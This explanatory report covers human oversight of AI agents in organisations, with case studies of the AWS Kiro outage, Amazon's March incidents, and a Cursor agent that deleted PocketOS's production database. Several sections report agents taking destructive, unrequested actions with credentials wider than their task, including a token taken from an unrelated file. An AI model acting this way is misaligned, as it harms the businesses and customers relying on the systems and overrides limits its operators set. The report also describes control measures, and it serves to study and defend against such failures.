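# Human oversight of AI agents in organisations: engineering, security, compliance and leadership

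## What oversight and assurance mean when software acts by itself

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools that can change other systems. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, while an agent can also look up the order, pay the refund and send the letter. Organisations now use agents to release code, move data between systems, answer customers and make payments. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people set limits on an agent, watch it, and can correct, override or stop it. Assurance means gathering and checking evidence that the agent and its controls work as claimed.

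Oversight and assurance are both older than AI agents. Airlines and industrial plants have long had people supervising automatic systems, and safety engineers in those fields learned to write down why they believed a system was safe. Agents make both jobs harder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives one reason in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026): an agent works with less human oversight than a chatbot, so it has more room to misread what the user wanted.

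### The parts of an agent, and one small task

Definitions of an agent vary, but most agents have much the same parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists them. The model, usually a large language model, does the reasoning, taking in text and producing text. Instructions, written in ordinary language, describe the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or from the organisation's files. Tools let the agent search a database, write a file or make a payment. The May 2026 version added to the list controls, such as access rights and requirements for human approval, and logs of what the agent did.

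Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that her house number is 14, not the 41 on file. The agent's software combines the email with the standing instructions and anything relevant in memory, and sends it all to the model. The model returns a plan (find the record, compare, correct, reply) and a first tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its inputs. Here the tool is search and the input is the customer's email address. Ordinary software outside the model reads the call, checks that the agent may use the tool, runs the search and returns the result to the model. The model then calls an update tool, giving the customer number, the field to change and the new value.

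An approval checkpoint is a point at which the agent may not proceed until a person agrees. If the shop has put one here, the software holds the call and shows it to an employee. Once the employee agrees, the database replaces 41 with 14. The log records the call, the old value and the approver's name, and the model drafts a reply to the customer. If the shop protects that log from later changes, it has an audit trail, a record of what the agent did, on whose authority, and who approved it.

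The database changed only when software outside the model ran the update. Many of the most dependable controls apply after the model proposes a call and before software executes it. A limit that software enforces at that point is a system-level control, and it holds whatever text the model produces. An instruction never to touch credit limits is only part of the model's input, and IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits set by instruction.

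Errors can enter at any step. The plan may not match the customer's request, or the model may call the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong input. If two members of a household share an email address, the search returns two records and the model may pick the wrong one. The update then runs without error but changes the wrong person's record.

### What an agent can do, and what it decides

Calling an agent "powerful" conflates two properties that IMDA separates, action-space and autonomy. Action-space is what an agent is technically able to do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved.

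IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and action-space with a software-engineering agent. One version has a good deal of autonomy but a small action-space. It can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, and it chooses where to look, but it cannot write to anything. A second version can browse the web and modify files, but has less autonomy because it needs a person's approval at each step or must follow a fixed procedure. A third has a large action-space and a good deal of autonomy. It browses, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure can be, while autonomy affects how likely one is.

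Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, limits action-space. The shop's agent needs to read customer records and write to the contact fields. It doesn't need to delete records or change credit limits, so its update tool should not be able to do either. The rule is harder to apply to agents that operate a whole computer screen, since they can do almost anything a person sitting there could.

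IMDA describes autonomy using four levels of human involvement, adapted from a scale by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. At the strictest level, "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action, even the search for the record. Under "agent and human collaborate", the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. Under "agent operates, human approves", the agent needs approval only after failures or for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Under "agent operates, human observes", the agent finishes the task without asking for approval, though a person may audit its actions afterwards.

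The address correction shows how the two similar-sounding middle levels differ. Under collaboration, an employee sees the correction before it is made because it is a database write. At the next level, probably nobody does, because it is hardly a critical step.

### Why checking each output no longer suffices

A person can read a chatbot's answer before doing anything with it, but an agent may have acted many times before anyone reads its output. IMDA notes that agents' speed makes it hard for oversight to detect and prevent an unauthorised action before it does harm.

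Some harm is also permanent. The shop can restore a house number in seconds if the log kept the old value, but it cannot call back a letter with account details that has already gone to the wrong house. Such actions seem to be a small share of the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with its developer interface. According to a summary by the vendor Darwin AI, 0.8% of actions through the developer interface were irreversible (8,000 in every million), 80% came from agents with some form of safeguard, and 73% had a human in the loop "in some way", which could cover several of IMDA's levels. Anthropic was studying the use of its own product. Close to half of the tool use was software engineering, where people can test and reverse mistakes fairly easily, so the irreversible share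 may well be higher in customer correspondence or payments.

Errors also carry into later steps. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure, and later orders are then too large or too small. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and steps fail independently, a 20-step task comes out right about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 61%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and agents sometimes catch their own mistakes.

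AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, so an organisation that reviews its controls annually may be applying them to a much more capable agent by the next review. A person who looks only at the finished product of a 27-hour task has to check work that would take a skilled person more than three working days, however quickly the agent produced it.

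The measure has limits that matter when deciding what to delegate. Most of the tasks are software tasks. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any single horizon in hours. A 50% success rate is also too low for some work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warned that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Organisations cannot look up a horizon for that level of reliability, because measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more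 tasks, and very short ones, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

Having people watch more closely may not solve these problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that close watching wears people out. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Both reflect what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the worse prepared they are when they have to step in. The 2026 paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation, so it is better evidence that close watching has this effect than of how large the effect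 is in any particular workplace.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if reviewers never tired. Its example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approves each action, she makes all the decisions again and gains little by delegating. If she only looks at overall patterns from time to time, she will notice some harms after they have happened. The paper proposes moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. The head sets the rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation in advance, the agent works within them, and she then inspects the records and revises the rules.

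This argument seems right, but it is philosophical and not backed by a trial. The scheme relies on the person who sets the rules to foresee what matters, and on the agent to apply them as she meant. Baum and colleagues say it can break down through failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and they reserve live intervention for cases that the rules identify in advance.

### What counts as assurance

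If much of the oversight happens before the agent runs, people need reasons to believe that the limits will hold. Safety engineers set out those reasons in an assurance case, which *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes as a structured argument about why evidence supports a claim. Test reports alone are not an assurance case, because someone still has to explain why the tests support the claim.

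The shop might claim that its agent cannot change a credit limit. Its evidence would be the permission settings on the update tool and a test in which staff told the agent to raise a limit and the database rejected the change. The argument is that the database enforces the permission whatever the model outputs. This assumes that the agent cannot reach another credential with wider access, and a careful assurance case states that assumption.

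No permission setting can establish that the agent picks the right customer. The shop has to test the agent on many requests, including awkward ones such as the shared email address, and argue that the tests resemble real use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes between demonstrative arguments, which proceed by deduction, and empirical evidence from testing, user studies and deliberate attacks. The credit-limit claim will usually be easier to defend, which is a good reason to turn as many claims as possible into claims about permissions.

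Assurance cases are harder to apply to agents. *Accountable partial understanding* points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence and changes that people manage. With an agent, a supplier may update the underlying model, and AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. If the model changes after the shop's trial, the trial results describe an earlier version of the agent.

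The value of the evidence also depends on who gathered it. In an internal check, the organisation's own staff test the agent, read its logs or recheck a sample of approvals. They know the system best, but they may be under pressure to launch it.

Independent testers need both access and freedom to report what they find. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that they cannot check part of the evidence themselves. Standards for such arrangements are starting to appear. One is AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations, and METR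 (2025) lists a contribution to it among its work.

Certification means that an outside body audits an organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate. The certificate's value as evidence depends on what the standard covers, which may be how a company manages AI in general rather than how a given agent behaves. Under regulatory supervision, a public authority has the legal power to demand documents, order changes or impose penalties, though it often works from records the organisation itself has kept.

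### Where people make the decisions

IMDA divides oversight of an agent among leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The table arranges these responsibilities by the points at which an organisation makes decisions, adds a row for compliance, and shows how each applies to the shop's agent.

| Decision point | What people decide there | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Board and executives | Permitted uses, limits on data access, how much risk to accept | Agents may correct contact details but not credit terms |
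| Design: product managers and engineers | Tools, permissions, instructions, approval checkpoints, contents of the log | The update tool writes only to contact fields, and the log keeps old values |
| Security review: cybersecurity team | Baseline safeguards, credentials, which attacks to try | Staff test an email that contains hidden instructions |
| Compliance: legal and risk staff | Which laws and internal rules apply, what evidence to keep | Rules on personal data settle who may read the log, and for how long |
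| Release: product owner | Whether the test results justify a launch, and for which users first | The agent starts in one region, with approval for every change |
| Daily operation: employees who use or supervise the agent | Whether to approve, correct or stop an action, and when to report a fault | An employee rejects a change to the wrong customer's record |

Controls never remove all the risk, so someone has to decide whether to accept what remains, which is called the residual risk. IMDA assigns that decision to "organisations", which leaves each organisation to name the person who makes it.

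The order of these decisions matters as much as who makes them. An organisation that assesses risk early can still ask whether the task needs an agent at all. That question is much harder to raise once a team has spent months on the agent and promised it to the sales department. In the shop's case, a web form where customers edit their own address would do the job with fixed rules and no model.

Other losses are technical. If the engineers gave the agent a general database password instead of a narrow update tool, an assessor who arrives late cannot shrink its action-space without rebuilding the tool and whatever now depends on it. If nobody arranged for the log to keep old values, the shop cannot reverse past errors and has no record of how often they happened. At that stage, it is still easy to add another line to the instructions, another alert or another approval request. But an instruction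 is the weak kind of limit, and alerts and requests need human attention, which was already in short supply.

In a case study that IMDA published, Dayos, a company that automates office work, describes how it assessed risk before its agent for internal IT requests went live. It scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then kept the riskiest types, about a tenth of all requests, away from the agent.

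## Amazon: an agent working with an engineer's permissions

Dayos decided before launch which requests its agent would never handle, but Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, announced one of its main limits on production changes only after something had gone wrong. In mid-December 2025 a disruption in mainland China hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending. The engineer involved was using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon had launched that July and also sells to other companies. The Financial Times traced the outage to the agent, while Amazon blamed the engineer's access.

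### Two accounts of the December outage

The newspaper published its story in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is roughly the set of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

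Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". In cloud computing, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job.

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Kiro deleted a live environment in order to rebuild it | An engineer's role allowed more than it should have |
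| Size | 13 hours, in a system that customers used | "Extremely limited": one service in one region, and no customer inquiries |
| AI's part | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have done the same |
| Second approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Mandatory for production access since the incident |
| Other incidents | A second one, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | None in AWS |
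| Evidence | Unnamed insiders | Company statements, with the internal review unpublished |

Amazon disputed only where in the company a second incident had happened. It called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in mainland China, that the engineer was using Kiro, and that the role was too broad. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted anything. The extent of the outage is also uncertain. Amazon said it affected one of its two regions in mainland China, whereas Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, wrote that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate Chinese system. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills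 and often criticises AWS.

Neither the insiders' accounts nor Amazon's is strong evidence. The unnamed insiders may have seen only part of what happened. Amazon has the logs, but it also has a commercial interest in defending its product, and The Stack counted only about one full public post-mortem a year from the company. The facts Amazon conceded while defending itself are probably the safest to rely on.

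### Was it an access fault or an AI fault?

Amazon is right that access was a cause, because with a narrower role, AWS's access controls would have blocked the deletion whatever Kiro proposed. But on the Financial Times's account, the agent's choice was also a cause, because a smaller repair would have done no harm that day, even with the same broad role. Access controls may have been misconfigured, as Amazon says, but it doesn't follow that the cause was "not AI".

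Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts this but responds that no person made the error. Neither point establishes how often people and agents would each make such an error, which matters more. An engineer can hold surplus permissions for years without using them, because deleting a live environment is a drastic way to fix a small fault. An agent may be more likely to try it. In IMDA's terms, Amazon was talking about action-space and the newspaper's sources about autonomy, and a failure like this requires both. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates that would let anyone check.

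In a smaller case with the same structure, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a setup mistake Grigorev made on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent, and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

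"User error" is the weakest part of Amazon's explanation. Amazon has not disclosed who configured the role, and it may not have been the engineer who used it. Amazon had also left a way for one person to change a live system alone, and it was pressing its engineers to use these tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Once managers ask most engineers to work through an agent, they become responsible for the permissions that agents inherit.

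### How a software change normally reaches customers

Amazon has a careful process for changing production, the live systems that customers use. AWS (2021) described it in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reprinted a 2020 article by Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer.

Suppose an engineer wants to fix a wrong total in a cost report. In most software teams she would edit the code on a separate branch, a working copy where her mistakes affect nobody. At AWS a teammate must then review and approve the change before she merges it into the main version. The teammate checks that the code is correct and has enough tests, and that the team could safely undo the change. The pipeline (the automated system that carries changes to production) blocks any change that nobody has reviewed. Normally no person looks at the change again after this review.

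The pipeline builds the program, tests its parts, and installs it in a series of trial environments, the last of which is as close to production as AWS can make it. It then releases the new version in stages, first to a single machine or similarly small unit, which typically handles no more than a tenth of the requests in its area, then to the rest of one quiet region, then to larger groups of regions. The pipeline monitors the release between stages, for at least an hour after the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first region. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. If errors rise above a set level, the system restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has started to investigate.

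AWS sends changes to infrastructure and settings through the same kind of pipeline as code, so replacing an environment would ordinarily go through one too. Even urgent fixes go through every step. The team can shorten the waits only after very senior engineers have examined the change.

These protections apply only to changes made through the pipeline. An engineer whose role allows direct changes to production can bypass it, and so can an agent that inherits the role. When the agent sends a delete command, the cloud's management software carries it out if the role has permission to delete. The deletion doesn't go through a branch, tests or a teammate's review, and it isn't limited to one machine first. Automatic rollback is little help because it needs an existing environment in which to reinstall an earlier version of a program.

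This is the most natural reading of the reported facts, though neither side has published the sequence of commands. It would also mean that AWS had not followed its own advice. In the 2021 comments, it urged government agencies to minimise people's direct access to live systems, to compare the permissions they had granted with those people used, and to continuously remove any that were unused.

### Whose approval counts

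Amazon's defence also rests on its claim that Kiro by default requests authorisation "before taking any action". Kiro's documentation only partly supports this. *Autopilot*, a page last updated in May 2026, describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking at each step, but according to Kiro's privacy and security page, the agent asks before running any command that the user has not marked as trusted. For the command-line version, Kiro's *Security considerations* lists only reading as trusted by default, and version 1.0 had introduced similar defaults by August 2026. The dated pages are all later than the incident, and Amazon has not disclosed which version or settings the engineer used.

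Kiro's default of asking for approval matters less than it seems, because the request goes to whoever is running the agent. If Kiro did ask and the engineer agreed, only one person approved the deletion.

The two-person rule requires a second person to agree to a change. AWS's *Best practice 5.2* recommends the rule to customers even if they already apply least privilege, because someone must still hold critical permissions such as the power to delete data. Accounts differ on what AWS itself required before December. The Decoder says engineers normally needed a second approval, while Gizmodo says Kiro's own proposals needed approval from two people. Afterwards AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training. The Stack noted that AWS had not explained who counts as a peer, or whether the review requirement covers access by an agent.

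Requiring approval for "production access" leaves another gap. Some organisations grant extra permissions for a limited time and a stated purpose, such as fixing a particular fault, which AWS calls temporary elevated access. A colleague who approves such a request from a person has a fair idea of what she will do with it. With an agent, the colleague may be approving access before the agent has worked out its plan. If the December engineer had asked for an hour in production to repair Cost Explorer, a reasonable colleague might well have agreed, and Kiro could still have deleted the environment. For destructive commands, the second person has to see the command itself. Giving the agent its own identity, with fewer rights than its operator, would reduce what needs approval.

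### The March outages and the deleted reference to AI

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. On 2 March shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March it lost another 6.3 million. The order figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the outages. A briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single faulty change broke a great deal, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors (Fortune, 2026, citing the Financial Times). The Financial Times saw two versions of the document. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the earlier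 version mentioned AI, but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting.

Amazon published a second rebuttal on 11 March, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

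Amazon's statement that "None involved AI-written code" can be true without contradicting the phrase deleted from the first draft of the briefing. A change that an engineer types in on an agent's advice is AI-assisted, even though no AI wrote it. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because the bad advice is part of why the engineer made the error, even if weak safeguards explain why it spread so far.

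The dispute over approval rules is also about wording. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's agreement for AI-assisted changes. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon denied this and said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Yet the documents that Business Insider obtained describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of the most important retail systems. During the reset, two people must review an engineer's work before a change, the engineer must record the change in an approval tool, and automated checks apply central reliability rules. Amazon's denial and the documents can both be right if the reset covers every change to those systems,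 whether or not an AI tool was involved.

That would be a sensible design, since reviewers would not have to work out how much of a change came from an AI, and it fits the reported causes. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage followed a production change released without the formal documentation and approval process. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* adds that in some of the failures since the third quarter of 2025, the requirement for two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed. AI caused at most some of these incidents, but a missing second approval appears in both the December and the March accounts.

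### How a cause gets to the people in charge

Information about an incident's cause passes through several people before it reaches executives. The engineer knows whether an agent was involved. A reviewer writes up the incident, which Amazon does through an internal procedure called Correction of Error. Someone then condenses several write-ups into a briefing for executives. At each stage a person picks a category, and "user error" is broad enough to cover an engineer who mistyped a command, one who trusted a bad answer, and one whose agent deleted an environment.

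The deletion in March may have been innocent. The first draft may have overstated AI's role, and an editor may have corrected it once the reviews showed a single case. Amazon says that the Financial Times later corrected some of its first claims. But the company had strong reasons to prefer the shorter version, because it had an adoption target to meet and Kiro to sell. Either way, executives who read only the final document would not have learned that a colleague had seen a pattern. Treadwell evidently had some concern, because he acknowledged in a note that CNBC obtained that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

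A better incident record would describe AI's role separately from the cause of the incident. It would show whether an agent advised on, wrote or executed the change, whose permissions it used, who approved the action, and whether the change went through the pipeline. Reviewers can answer these questions without agreeing on whom to blame, and anyone who edited out the answers would be removing facts.

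Management also needs to know how many changes went well. If 70% of all changes involve AI, then about 70% of incidents will involve it even when AI is no riskier than a person, so a list of AI-related incidents is weak evidence by itself that AI is riskier. The useful comparison is failures per thousand changes, with and without AI, for systems of similar importance. Amazon could presumably calculate this if its records note AI use in successful changes as well as failed ones. Without this comparison, there is little evidence for calling the incidents either a "coincidence" or a "trend".

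### What a second reviewer costs

A second review takes time from people who understand the system, and AI coding tools increase the demand for that time. Suppose, as an invented example, a team makes 40 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them takes 20 hours a week with one reviewer per change and 40 with two. If AI doubles the number of changes, having two reviewers takes 80 hours, the full-time work of two engineers. Under any second-review rule, the hours grow with the number of changes in the same way.

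Each change may also need more careful reading. Nolan cites a December 2025 report by CodeRabbit, which examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. If all the invented team's changes were now AI-written, reviewers would have 3.4 times as many issues to find. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it benefits from this finding, and open-source projects may not resemble Amazon's internal systems.

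In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, also cited by Nolan, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior engineers. A strict approval rule would call on senior engineers most. Both sets of figures predate the models now in use, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes per change. That would not necessarily reduce engineers' workload, because better models also lead teams to produce more.

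An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one anonymous remark, but it describes the automation bias that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. If a second approver has not read the change, their approval delays it and adds a name to the log but provides no protection.

Layoffs make the problem worse. By Roytburg's account, Amazon laid off roughly 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn argues that mandatory peer review depends on the people the company has been laying off. Most of those laid off in October were middle managers, so Amazon may have lost fewer qualified reviewers than one might expect from the totals, but his argument still applies to any company that counts on AI to reduce its engineering staff while adding approvals.

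Human reviewers probably cannot keep up for long if every AI-written change needs a second reviewer. Reserving the second reviewer for a small class of changes is much more realistic, and Amazon's reset goes some way towards that by covering about 335 systems for 90 days. Deleting a production environment is an even better candidate for second review, because it should be rare and a mistake could do serious damage. For other changes, Treadwell promised longer-term safeguards that are "deterministic and agentic", meaning fixed rules and AI tools that check changes. Fixed rules have the clearer advantage here, because a permission setting that stops an agent from deleting a live environment takes none of a reviewer's time, however much code the agents write.

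## PocketOS and Binance: credentials, backups and an identity for each agent

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, had no such permission setting in April 2026, when a coding agent misjudged a task and deleted the company's production database with a single command. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and no attacker was involved. Six months later, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by taking over one of the exchange's own AI tools. In both cases, access was wider than the work required.

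### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day, 25 April, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system where engineers test changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details were not the ones the system expected.

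An engineer would probably have asked a colleague for the right details. The agent instead tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space where the hosting company Railway kept PocketOS's data. Deleting it required a token, a string of characters that a program presents to prove it has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any command, including deleting volumes.

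The agent sent the command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to control a service. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and its backups, because Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data. The newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

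Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may not match what produced the action. The reply is better evidence that the agent had rules against destructive commands in its input when it sent the command, because the rules it quoted were consistent, Crane writes, with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules.

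### Railway's reply and the recovery

Railway confirmed most of this. In the company's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reprints the same command and accepts that the API ran it immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had a reputation to protect, so the facts they agree on are fairly reliable. They disagreed about tokens and backups.

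Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that this one had access to the whole account, and conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious. Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API*, the documentation for developers, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) and for a single environment within one project. These options limit where a token works, but for tokens that customers create in Railway's dashboard, the page lists no limits on what a token can do there, such as letting it change domains but not delete storage.

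Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of fires, hardware failures and similar disasters, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered the database with all its data.

Crane says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, yet more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once Crane and Cooper made direct contact. Both men give that figure. By then Crane's post was on its way to millions of views, and other customers cannot rely on getting that kind of attention when they need to recover data.

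One of them had received a much less helpful answer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, after asking for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. So Railway's staff already knew about the difference. Cooper told Leib that the improvements Railway was discussing with Crane had been in development before the incident.

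Some secondary reports are wrong or out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records "significant data loss", which was true only until the recovery. Leib's article describes Cursor as Railway's product, though the two companies are separate. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes PocketOS as using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane says the task was in staging. These two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because the agent was assigned to staging but could also reach production once it had the token.

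### Which control would have stopped each step

Five things had to go wrong in turn, and a different control could have interrupted each of them.

| Step | Control that would have stopped it | Who could have applied it | Railway's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | No stored tokens where the agent can read them | PocketOS | Offers agents a browser sign-in with short-lived tokens |
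| A token made for domains could delete storage | A token limited to domain changes | Railway | Dashboard tokens still have no listed limit by type of command |
| Work in staging reached production | A token limited to staging | PocketOS, though Railway's design made the mistake easy | Promised to make each token's reach clearer |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | A delay, or a confirmation the agent cannot give | Railway | Waits 48 hours before deleting for good |
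| The backups disappeared with the data | A copy under a separate login | PocketOS and Railway | Also delays deleting the backups |

A staging token would have protected the database, but it would not have worked for Crane's original purpose if the domains belonged to the live service. Changing a production domain requires access to production, and a token limited only by environment then also gives access to the production data. Least privilege depends on which permissions the host lets customers remove, so PocketOS could not have created a token for domains alone if Railway did not offer one.

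Limits on staff access may not apply to tokens either. Railway can restrict which staff see which projects, but according to Railway's *Access groups*, turning on this feature does not change what a workspace token can reach. A company could therefore remove an engineer's access to a project while a workspace token saved on the engineer's laptop can still reach it.

Crane wanted hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would not achieve that, because an agent can type the name too. A message to the owner's phone is better, but an email would fail if the agent could read the inbox.

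Railway chose to delay permanent deletion. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted in the dashboard already did. The delay doesn't prevent an outage, since the database still disappears from the running service, but it makes the mistake reversible. It also requires no attention until something has gone wrong, which matters when people are already answering too many approval requests. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, but a company that loses a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening may not look until Monday, after the recovery period has ended.

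For deletion, I would prioritise the delay over the other controls because one change by the host protects every customer, including those who chose the wrong token. A confirmation is more useful where a delay cannot help, such as before an agent publishes private data.

A review step can also fail. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer posting as johanstivenrengifo reported that the agent deleted the database and set up an empty one after they asked it to analyse a connection error. The report is unconfirmed, and the customer may have approved the change without realising what it included.

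### A backup the agent cannot reach

Backups protect against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. A copy stored beside the original helps when someone corrupts a few records, but not when someone deletes the storage. Railway still stores backups this way. Its *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to its most common type of database, warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that deleting a volume or project leaves only the copies the customer has exported elsewhere.

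That advice is more cautious than Abdelwahab's description of off-site disaster copies, and customers should base their plans on the advice. The disaster copies saved PocketOS, but customers cannot inspect them or test a restore.

The guide suggests exporting the database every night to a separate store, either at Railway or with another company. Using another company gives better protection against an agent. An account token allows any action its owner can take across the account, so an agent that found one could presumably delete a store at Railway as well. The backup program needs permission to add copies, but nothing an agent can reach should have permission to delete them.

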